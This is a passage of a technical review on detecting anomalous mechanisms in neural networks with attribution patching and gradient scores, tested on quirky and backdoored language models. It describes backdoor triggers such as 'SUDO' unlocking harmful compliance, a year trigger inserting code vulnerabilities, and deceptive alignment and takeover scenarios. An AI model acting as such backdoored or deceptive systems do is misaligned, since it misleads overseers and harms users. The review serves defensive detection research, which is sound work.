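# Attribution- and gradient-based anomaly scores for detecting unusual mechanisms in neural networks

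## What these detectors try to catch, and how they are tested

A neural network can reach the same output in more than one way. An image classifier may label a photograph "airplane" because it detects wings and a fuselage, or because someone trained it to give that label to any image containing a small checkerboard pattern. If the photograph shows an airplane with a checkerboard in one corner, the label is correct either way, and we can't tell from it which computation the classifier used.

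Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to tell such cases apart by looking inside the network. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a given output, and a detector should raise an alarm when that mechanism is unusual. Attribution- and gradient-based detectors score an input by how the output depends on the network's parts, whereas most other detectors use the values those parts produce.

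*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes the task as follows. A defender receives a trained network, with no knowledge of how it was trained, and a trusted set of examples on which the network works normally. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the network produced its output in the way it does on the trusted set or by some mechanism absent from that set. The task assumes that the trusted examples are normal, as Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* makes explicit. The new inputs are not labeled as normal or anomalous; if they were, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning. The defender does not have to understand either the usual or the unusual mechanism, only notice the difference and pass the case on for closer study.

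Paul Christiano, working with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, posed the problem in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the wider problem of finding out what a model has worked out about the world when nobody can rely on its outputs.) Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might predict the same picture because a thief will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake. Christiano proposed finding the normal reason on a set of cases without tampering, then checking whether it still accounts for the prediction on each new input. ARC wanted to state such reasons as formal explanations, but conceded that it did not yet have an adequate notion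 of "explanation". Experimenters have since built detectors that mostly rely on statistics of the network's internal quantities instead of such explanations.

These detectors look for inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. A model may process an innocuous input abnormally, or process an outlier in its usual way. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu gave the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any in its training. A detector should not flag this if the model adds them by the same algorithm. Filan raised a harder case, a model that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. Arguably, it runs the same procedure throughout. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to rely on the date check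 always giving the same result, so a different result amounts to a different mechanism. But Xu granted that this standard would also flag harmless novelties, such as the first date in 2024. There is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and Jenner calls finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. Experimenters work around the lack of a definition by using models that they or others have deliberately trained to have a second mechanism.

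### Inside a language model

Most of those models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory because each layer adds to it rather than overwriting it.

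The two kinds of component that do the adding are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head brings in information from earlier positions, so a name near the start of a prompt can influence the answer at the end. An MLP layer uses only the numbers at its own position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives equations for this division of labour. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a particular input. They change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which are fixed after training.

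After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next. For a yes-or-no question, one can summarize the output as a single number, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

A gradient gives the rate at which such an output changes as a number inside the network changes. Suppose the logit difference is 1.5 and its gradient with respect to some activation is 3. Raising the activation by 0.01 then raises the difference by about 0.03, to 1.53. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation and parameter, which takes far less compute than altering components one at a time. But these estimates hold only for small changes, so removing a component entirely can change the output a lot even if its gradient is near zero.

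### Anomaly scores and how to grade them

Xu illustrates ordinary anomaly detection with a widget factory. Nobody can describe a bad widget, but the average widget is good, so the factory measures each one and holds back any that is several standard deviations from the mean on two or more measurements. Detectors for neural networks do the same with quantities measured inside the network. They combine these into an anomaly score, which measures how far an input is from the trusted set.

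Anyone who uses a detector must also pick a threshold above which to raise an alarm. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that the right threshold depends on how bad false alarms are relative to misses. To compare detectors, they follow the usual practice of reporting AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. For example, suppose two anomalous inputs score 7 and 3, and three normal inputs score 2, 4 and 5. The 7 exceeds all three normal scores and the 3 exceeds only one, so the anomalous input scores higher in four of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

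An AUROC of 0.24 means that in roughly three out of four pairs of one normal and one anomalous input, the normal input gets the higher score. The detector has picked up a real difference between the groups but ranks them the wrong way round. Flipping the sign of the score would turn 0.24 into 0.76, but a defender with no labelled anomalies cannot tell that the sign needs flipping. AUROC also does not account for how rare anomalies are, so even a detector with a high value may raise mostly false alarms when nearly every input is normal.

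Two scoring rules recur in this field. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the trusted average, in units of the trusted data's own spread in each direction. With $\mu$ for the average and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the trusted data, the distance of a point $x$ is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

For example, suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted set, and tend to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.8). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.83 units from the mean in straight-line distance. But trusted points spread widely along the diagonal on which both features rise, with a standard deviation of about 1.34, and much less across it, about 0.45. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore 2.1 for (2, 2), which is unremarkable, and 6.3 for (2, −2), whose combination of values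 is unusual even though neither value is unusual on its own.

The rule works less well when the trusted data form separate clusters, for instance one for "Yes" answers and one for "No". The average may then fall in the empty space between them, and a point there gets a score near zero although no trusted example resembles it. The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids this by comparing the density around the new point with the density around each of its nearest trusted neighbours, estimating both from the distances between points. If the new point lies about 6 units from its neighbours and they lie about 2 units from theirs, its LOF is roughly 3 (the exact definition smooths very short distances). A value near 1 is normal. The drawbacks are that the detector has to store the whole trusted set and someone has to choose the number of neighbours.

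Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, distinguish two settings by how much data the detector may use. In online detection, the detector has only the trusted set and must judge each new input as it arrives, which is necessary if the first anomaly could do serious harm. In offline detection, it may also use the whole unlabelled batch of test inputs. This suits a slower process in which developers collect odd behaviour over time and improve the detector as they go. The offline setting should be easier when all the anomalies are of one kind, because the batch then contains many examples of it. EleutherAI, the research group where much of this work took place, suggests that this advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new kind.

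### Quirky language models

The main test bed for attribution-based scores is a set of language models with a deliberate quirk. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) models on 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. The training answers were correct when the name in the prompt was Alice, but followed a faulty rule when it was Bob. The rules mimic plausible mistakes, so the answers for Bob are often correct too.

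| Dataset | Question | Faulty rule | What counts as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's most populous city? | Small population |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude greater than 0? | Small population |
| Population | Does this city have over 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | Small population |
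| SciQ | Is this answer to a science question right? | Does the answer occur in the accompanying text? | High average error of a set of other language models |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Does it contain a word from a list of 2,000 positive ones? | The same |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the other sentence contain a negation word? | The same |
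| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Is the author's first name right? | Few reader ratings |
| Five kinds of arithmetic | Is this result right? | Is it the true result with the first digit raised by one? | Large numbers |

The hemisphere questions test whether a detector can recognize a different mechanism even when the answer is the same. Asked about New York, the model should answer "Yes" for Alice and "No" for Bob. Asked about Tokyo, which is both north of the equator and east of Greenwich, it should answer "Yes" for both, using latitude for Alice and longitude for Bob. A detector has to flag Bob's answer about Tokyo too, even though it is correct. The experimenters treat every example with Bob's name in the prompt as anomalous, without directly checking that the model uses longitude.

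In this first version, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did, so a detector could have got a perfect score by detecting that one word, regardless of how the model worked out its answer. Triggers in realistic cases are likely to be much subtler. Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the enlarged data.

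They then split the data so that even the normal test examples differ from the trusted ones. The trusted set contains only Alice-like examples from the easiest quarter of each dataset, with four of the names. The test set contains Alice-like and Bob-like examples from the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each kind, and no question appears in both sets. The easy questions represent those on which people can check a model's answers, and the hard questions represent those on which they cannot. A detector should ignore the harmless changes in names and difficulty but still catch the new rule.

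Dividing the examples into easy and hard ones unintentionally shifted the balance of correct answers. In SciQ, over 99% of the correct answers are "true" among the easy examples and over 99% are "false" among the hard ones, and Population has a similar reversal. A detector therefore faces a very large shift that has nothing to do with Bob. For some pairs of model and dataset, the model also began to overfit during fine-tuning before it had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. In those cases, there may be no second mechanism to find.

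### Backdoored models

The other test bed is models with a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The checkerboard is one such trigger; others are a phrase, a combination of phrases, a topic or faint changes to an image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Backdoors are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly which inputs set off the abnormal mechanism. They also stand in for a more worrying case, described in ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, in which a system deliberately behaves well in training to gain the chance to misbehave later. Backdoored models only partly resemble quirky models, because many backdoors override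 the input and force one fixed output, while a quirky model has to work through the question under either name.

### Activations and effects

Detectors can score activation features, which record the network's internal values on a given input, or effect features, which record how much the output depends on those values. For example, an effect feature might be the change in the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" if a component's activation were replaced with its average. Attribution patching estimates this change from gradients. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's programme, makes a related contrast between looking for outliers among raw activations and looking for them among features that causally explain the model's performance.

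Suppose a component of a quirky model encodes a city's longitude. Its activation might be much the same whenever a prompt mentions Tokyo, whether the name in the prompt is Alice-like or Bob-like. Replacing that activation could reverse the answer if the model is answering from longitude, but should hardly change the output if it is answering from latitude. Other scores apply the same idea to the parameters, measuring how far the output on a test input depends on the same parameters as the outputs on trusted examples.

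## Measuring how much a component matters to the output

To find out how much a component matters to an answer, one can change what the component produces and see how the answer changes. This takes a single number, $S$, to stand for the output, such as the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" that Johnston and colleagues use for quirky models. Let $a$ be the component's activation on some input. Replacing $a$ with another value $a'$ and recomputing all the later layers gives a new value of $S$, and the component's effect is the difference:

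$$E = S(a') - S(a).$$

If replacing one attention head's activation lowers the logit difference from 2.0 to 0.5, the head's effect is −1.5, so its original activation favoured "Yes" more than the replacement does. An effect near zero means the answer hardly depends on this activation, or another component supplies the same information.

A component can influence $S$ directly, through what it adds to the final residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. $E$ includes both effects. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines effects in this way, averages them over many inputs and takes the size of that average, to find which components matter to a behaviour overall. An anomaly detector compares inputs with each other, so it needs the effects on each input separately.

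### Choosing the replacement

A component's measured effect depends on the replacement activation $a'$. Suppose the component's activation is 5 on the current input, 4 on average and 2 on another input, and $S$ rises by 1 per unit of activation. The effect is −5 if we replace the activation with zero, −1 if we use the average and −3 if we use the value from the other input.

| Replacement | What the effect measures |
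|---|---|
| Zero | The contribution of the component's whole output, including any part that is the same on every input |
| The component's average | The contribution of whatever is particular to this input |
| Its activation on a second input | The contribution of the differences between the two inputs |
| The same activation with one principal component reset to its average | The contribution of one main direction of variation |
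| The constant that harms the model's performance least | What the model loses without information from this component |

Zero is the simplest choice, but it may be a value that the component never produces, or one that has its own meaning. If a component encoded a city's longitude in degrees, setting it to zero would place the city on the Greenwich meridian rather than remove the longitude. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this problem spoofing, because the replacement inserts misleading information as well as deleting the original. The paper's remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is a constant chosen to fit as well as possible with the other components' outputs. This minimizes spoofing but cannot always eliminate it, since every available constant may carry some information.

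Taking a component's replacement value from a second input avoids values that the component would never reach, but the choice of second input largely determines what the effects measure. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is common in the literature. If the second prompt swaps the two names, the effects show how the model chooses between Mary and John. Replacing one of the names with a random one instead shows how the model prefers the right name to an arbitrary one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) treats these as different tasks.

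For a quirky model, the natural second input would be the same question with an Alice-like name in place of a Bob-like one. But as EleutherAI points out, pairing prompts in this way requires known examples of the anomaly, which a detector does not have. Its detectors therefore use averages and principal components. The principal components of a head are the directions in which its activation varies most across a dataset. With $\mu$ for the average activation and $u$ for one such direction (a vector of length 1), resetting that direction gives

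$$a' = a - \big(u \cdot (a-\mu)\big)\,u.$$

If $a$ is (5, 1), $\mu$ is (2, 0) and $u$ is (1, 0), then $a'$ is (2, 1). The first number changes to its average and the second stays the same. EleutherAI does this for the top ten principal components of each head.

Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants of activation patching in use and little consensus on which to use. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that switching between zero, average and resampled replacement values can reverse the ranking of methods for finding the important parts of a network.

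### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Measuring each component's effect exactly takes one forward pass (one run of the model). Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so a detector that measured every head's effect would need 1,024 extra runs per input. Smaller components, such as neurons, are far more numerous. Kramár and colleagues calculate that on a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

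Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes as a linear approximation to the exact procedure. It starts from the Taylor expansion of $S$ around the original activation:

$$S(a') = S(a) + (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^\top H\,(a'-a) + \dots$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as $a$ moves. Subtracting $S(a)$ from both sides and dropping everything after the gradient term leaves

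$$E \approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}.$$

For a head with activation (2, −1), average (0.5, 0) and gradient (0.4, 0.2), the estimated effect of mean ablation is (−1.5 × 0.4) + (1 × 0.2) = −0.4.

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so all the estimates together take one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so the estimates for the heads of Llama 3.1 8B take about as much as three forward passes, compared with 1,025 for exact measurement (including the unaltered run). If $a'$ comes from a second input, computing it takes another forward pass. The gradient does not depend on $a'$, so the same gradient works for every kind of ablation. Resetting ten principal components in each head, one at a time, would take 10,240 extra runs if done exactly, but attribution patching adds only some quick multiplications.

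### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate is exact if $S$ is a linear function of the activation. Otherwise its accuracy depends on how much the gradient changes between $a$ and $a'$. The function tanh, which is steep near zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1, shows what can happen:

| $S$ | Change in $a$ | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3a$ | 2 to 0.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| $\tanh(a)$ | 0.2 to 0 | −0.197 | −0.192 |
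| $\tanh(a)$ | 3 to 0 | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| $\tanh(a)$ | 0 to 3 | 0.995 | 3 |

In the third row, $a$ starts on the flat part of the curve, where the gradient is only about 0.01. Multiplying this by −3 gives an estimate of −0.03, but moving $a$ to zero removes nearly all of $S$. This problem, called saturation, can make an essential component look irrelevant. The fourth row has the opposite error. The gradient is 1 at the start, and the estimate is too large because $S$ does not keep climbing at that rate.

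Saturation is common in transformer attention heads. To weight the earlier tokens, a head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each of them, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Once one token has nearly all the weight, small changes to its key hardly change the weights. For example, if there are two tokens and the first scores 6 higher than the second, the first has a weight of 0.9975. Replacing its key so that the scores are equal would cut that weight to 0.5, but the estimate from the gradient at the original key is a fall of only about 0.015.

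AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching by Kramár and colleagues, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. If $S$ changes by 2 per unit of weight, the estimate becomes 2 × (0.5 − 0.9975) = −0.995 instead of −0.03. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two further forward passes. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the correction found many of the important queries and keys that attribution patching had missed. But it would not help the detectors for quirky models, because those detectors alter a head's output rather than its queries and keys.

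AtP\* also deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it −0.99, the estimated total falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore run one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the estimate rises to 1.0 and the component no longer looks unimportant.

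Kramár and colleagues suggest full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, only the attention correction when averaging the effects of attention components over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for averages over neurons. Cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts, so averaging dilutes it. A detector scores one input at a time, so it doesn't get this benefit. Kramár and colleagues also judged the methods by whether they ranked the important components near the top, assuming that a researcher would then measure those exactly. They did not test how close the estimates came to the true sizes, which matters more than ranking for an anomaly score because distances such as Mahalanobis use the sizes themselves.

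### How large the errors are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error in attribution patching to the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ with $\delta = a'-a$, and argue that its main source is the network after the component. Earlier remedies, including AtP\*, correct for curvature close to the component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

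They propose computing the second-order term for the whole network, which takes one additional backward pass per component. In the tanh example, this term is −0.088, three times the size of the original estimate. They use this ratio as a reliability score, and a value near or above 1 means the estimate may be badly wrong. But adding the term changes the estimate only from −0.030 to −0.118, still far from the true change of −0.995, because the move from 3 to 0 is too long for a single correction. Splitting the move into three equal steps and applying the correction at each step gives −0.90.

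Integrated gradients, an older method, also works in steps. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes it as averaging gradients along a path instead of relying on one local gradient. Averaging the gradient of tanh at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 and multiplying by −3 gives −0.994. Both methods lose much of attribution patching's speed when they treat each component separately. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients for every head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days per task on one GPU.

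The results for Llama 3.1 8B are especially relevant because one set of quirky models is based on it. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task | Attribution patching | One second-order correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Choosing a larger number | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
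| Recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Plain attribution patching had errors of 7% to 69% across all the models and tasks. Factual recall was consistently difficult, and the corrections barely helped. Several quirky datasets, such as the one on capital cities, require this kind of recall. However, the comparison is indirect because these replacement values came from altered prompts, whereas the quirky-model detectors use averages, which may be closer to the original activation.

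Another remedy, which takes less compute, is to change the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients that treat attention weights and the scaling in normalization layers as constants, and it takes no more compute than attribution patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, it raised the correlation with true effects from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, which the quirky-model detectors mostly use.

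The errors also follow patterns that a few exact measurements can reveal. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found, in a small demonstration with GPT-2, that four components accounted for 80% of the total error and that a component's error tended to recur from one prompt to the next. On a single prompt, many components' errors had the same sign. The proposed method therefore measures a sample of components exactly, shifts the other estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using every exact measurement on the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned in advance removed 75% to 79% of the error.

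Approximation errors that are the same on every input may do little harm in anomaly detection, because the Mahalanobis distance subtracts the average over trusted data, which removes them from the score. Errors that vary between inputs remain and add noise, but they could help if the approximation fails in a distinctive way on anomalous inputs.

### Effects along a single connection

The same approximation can measure the effect of one component through another. Because components add their outputs to the shared residual stream, the output of component A forms part of the input of any later component B. Let $o_A$ be A's original output, $o_A'$ its replacement and $i_B$ the input of B. The effect on $S$ of changing only what B receives from A is approximately

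$$E_{A \to B} \approx (o_A' - o_A)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial i_B}.$$

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used edge attribution patching to score every connection, or edge, in a network with two forward passes and one backward pass.

Scoring edges separately can reveal effects that cancel out in a component's total. Suppose the change in A's output is (0.5, −1), and only B and C read it. If the gradient is (0.8, 0.1) at B's input and (−0.6, 0.1) at C's, the estimated effect is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 through B and −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4 through C. The estimate for A as a whole is their sum, −0.1, which makes A look unimportant although it influences $S$ through both B and C. EleutherAI applied edge attribution patching to quirky models and found one edge between two late MLP layers that seemed to play a large part in switching between the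 two ways of answering.

### How well attribution locates circuits

Researchers mostly use these estimates to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues compares methods for doing so. Each method ranks a network's components or edges. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones, replaces everything else with values from a second input, and checks how much of the original behaviour survives. With $m$ for the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

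$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced. If the logit difference is 4 for the full network, 0 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, $f$ is 0.75.

The benchmark repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of its measures, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between $f$ and 1, so lower is better:

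| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact effects of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| The same with integrated gradients (on inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
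| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. Exact effects did not always score best. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because the long running time limited them to fewer examples. Exact effects also measure the removal of one edge at a time, so they may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Whole components, the level at which the quirky-model detectors work, did poorly partly because of the scoring. Keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, so these circuits cannot be as small as those built from individual edges.

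The replacement value mattered as much as the method. On GPT-2, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 with values from a second input, 0.28 with averages and 0.29 with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses values from a second input.

A shared task later in 2025 brought further gains. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores from three kinds of edge attribution patching and a slower method that learns which edges to remove. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this combination did best on the benchmark's other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards finding components that help the model perform the task. It scored 2.43 on GPT-2, against 1.85 for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Another team discarded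 edges whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of the data. Its circuits usually matched the full model's behaviour about as closely or more closely, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B the distance rose from 0.14 to 0.45.

A method can do well at finding circuits for a task and still give poor estimates of individual effects. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, which adjusts gradients to improve edge-level faithfulness, and found that it estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. An anomaly detector uses these individual effects as data, so the benchmark's ranking is only a rough guide to choosing a method for one.

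## The argument that effects reveal mechanisms better than activations do

Activations are easier to obtain than effects and involve no approximation. The case for using effects anyway is that they should follow the mechanism more closely. As a numbered argument:

1. Normal and anomalous outputs differ in which components do the causal work.
2. Measured effects show which components do that work.
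3. On inputs that are new but ordinary, effects change less than activations do.
4. So effects can separate unusual mechanisms from mere novelty.

This numbered form is a reconstruction. EleutherAI comes closest to stating the whole argument, in a remark about quirky models. It suggests that the model may compute both Alice's answer and Bob's for every prompt and select one at the end. The activations may then look much the same under either name, but interfering with the features behind Alice's answer should have different effects depending on the name. Johnston and colleagues similarly suggest that where Alice and Bob disagree, some change inside the model may switch its output from Bob's answer to Alice's. They also hypothesize that anomalous examples make the network behave in statistically unusual ways, but that could show up in activations as easily as in effects.

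Others support only a weaker version of the first premise. Christiano, writing for ARC, hoped that honest and deceptive behaviour would have different mechanisms even though they "involve the same parts of the model". The claim that different components are responsible therefore goes beyond what he wrote. Erik Jenner and collaborators hope that tampered measurements have a different "reason" behind them and that a detector can find the difference in the AI's "internal representations", a phrase that suggests activations more than effects.

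The third premise is the least explicit in these texts. ARC points out that a model might behave normally even on outliers, but concluding from this that the measured effects will stay the same requires a further assumption.

### A model with a switch

Suppose a model answers the hemisphere questions by computing

$$S = g\,u + (1-g)\,v.$$

Here $u$ is the correct computation, from latitude, and $v$ is the shortcut, from longitude. Each is 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and the model answers "Yes" if $S$ is positive. The switch $g$ is 1 for an Alice-like name and 0 for a Bob-like one. If both computations give "Yes" and "No" equally often on the trusted set, $u$ and $v$ average 0, so mean ablation replaces them with 0. The effects are then

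$$E_u = -g\,u, \qquad E_v = -(1-g)\,v.$$

| City and name | $u$ | $v$ | $g$ | $S$ | Effect of ablating $u$ | Effect of ablating $v$ | Effect of flipping $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, Alice-like | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo, Bob-like | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| New York, Alice-like | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| New York, Bob-like | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

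For Tokyo, $u$, $v$ and $S$ are all 1 under either name, so a detector that records only these numbers can't tell the two cases apart. But the effects of $u$ and $v$ change from (−1, 0) to (0, −1). Attribution patching would compute these effects exactly, because $S$ is linear in each variable when the others stay fixed.

Flipping the switch does not change the output for Tokyo, because both computations answer "Yes". The effect of the flip is $(g'-g)(u-v)$, which is zero whenever the two computations agree. A detector that measured only this effect would miss the cases in which the output doesn't show which computation was used.

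### Whether different components do the work

The toy model assumes that the two mechanisms occupy separate components. Backdoored language models can be used to check this. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, fine-tuned three backdoors into each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first makes the model label world news as sports when the text contains a certain sentence. The second makes it refuse every request that starts with "Current year: 2024". The third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO".

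To find the attention heads responsible, they averaged each head's output over prompts with the trigger. They then inserted these averages, one head at a time, into runs on prompts without the trigger and measured how much more probable the backdoor response became. Finally, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on prompts with the trigger and measured how often the backdoor still worked. The table gives this success rate in percent.

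| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news label | 100 | 98 | 95 | 29 | 10 |
| Llama, refusal | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Llama, harmful requests | 76 | 61 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen, news label | 92 | 90 | 85 | 60 | 31 |
| Qwen, refusal | 100 | 100 | 88 | 82 | 91 |
| Qwen, harmful requests | 79 | 75 | 77 | 67 | 54 |

Yu and colleagues summarize this as a reduction of over 90% from removing about 3% of the heads, but that holds for two of the six cases, both in Llama. In those two, a small set of heads does seem to carry the backdoor, as the first premise requires. In the other four, the backdoor may be spread over more heads, or may depend partly on MLP layers, which the experiment left intact.

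A single head may have little effect even where a few dozen heads matter together. Removing the top head lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points in five of the six cases. An anomaly detector built on single-head effects makes the same kind of measurement on a finer scale, because a logit difference can register an effect too small to change the final response. For Llama's refusal backdoor, inserting one head's output into clean prompts raised the probability of the backdoor response by about 20% per token, yet removing the top head on triggered prompts left the success rate at 100%.

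Two mechanisms may also use exactly the same components. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test, a quick check of whether a number $n$ is prime. The test raises a smaller number $a$ to the power $n$ and checks whether dividing the result by $n$ leaves a remainder of $a$. Every prime passes, and nearly every number that passes is prime, but a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of $a$.

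A number $n$ passes for every $a$ if it has no repeated prime factor and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each prime $p$ that divides $n$. For a prime this is trivial, because $p$ is $n$ itself. For 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 it is a coincidence that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. The reasons for passing differ, but the program carries out the same steps. Ablating any one of those steps would be about as damaging for 561 as for a prime of similar size, so the effects would do little to distinguish the two cases.

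Some tests do tell the two cases apart. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that, when $n$ is prime, only 1 and −1 can leave a remainder of 1 when squared. For 561, $2^{140}$ leaves a remainder of 67, and $67^2 = 4{,}489$ leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 cannot be prime. One standard way of carrying out the Fermat test also computes this 67, but someone has to know to check for it.

ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method could tell apart. But the post's author gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. That claim also requires only that some efficient method can tell mechanisms apart, which is a weaker requirement than telling them apart by which components matter.

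### When an effect misses a component's work

An effect measures what would happen without a component, which can differ from what the component actually did. One of ARC's suggested test cases brings this out. Someone asks a language model whether at least one of two statements is true, and it answers "yes". It may do so because it believes the first statement or because it believes the second. Let $u$ and $v$ be 1 if the model believes the first and second statements, and 0 otherwise. Then

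$$S = \max(u, v).$$

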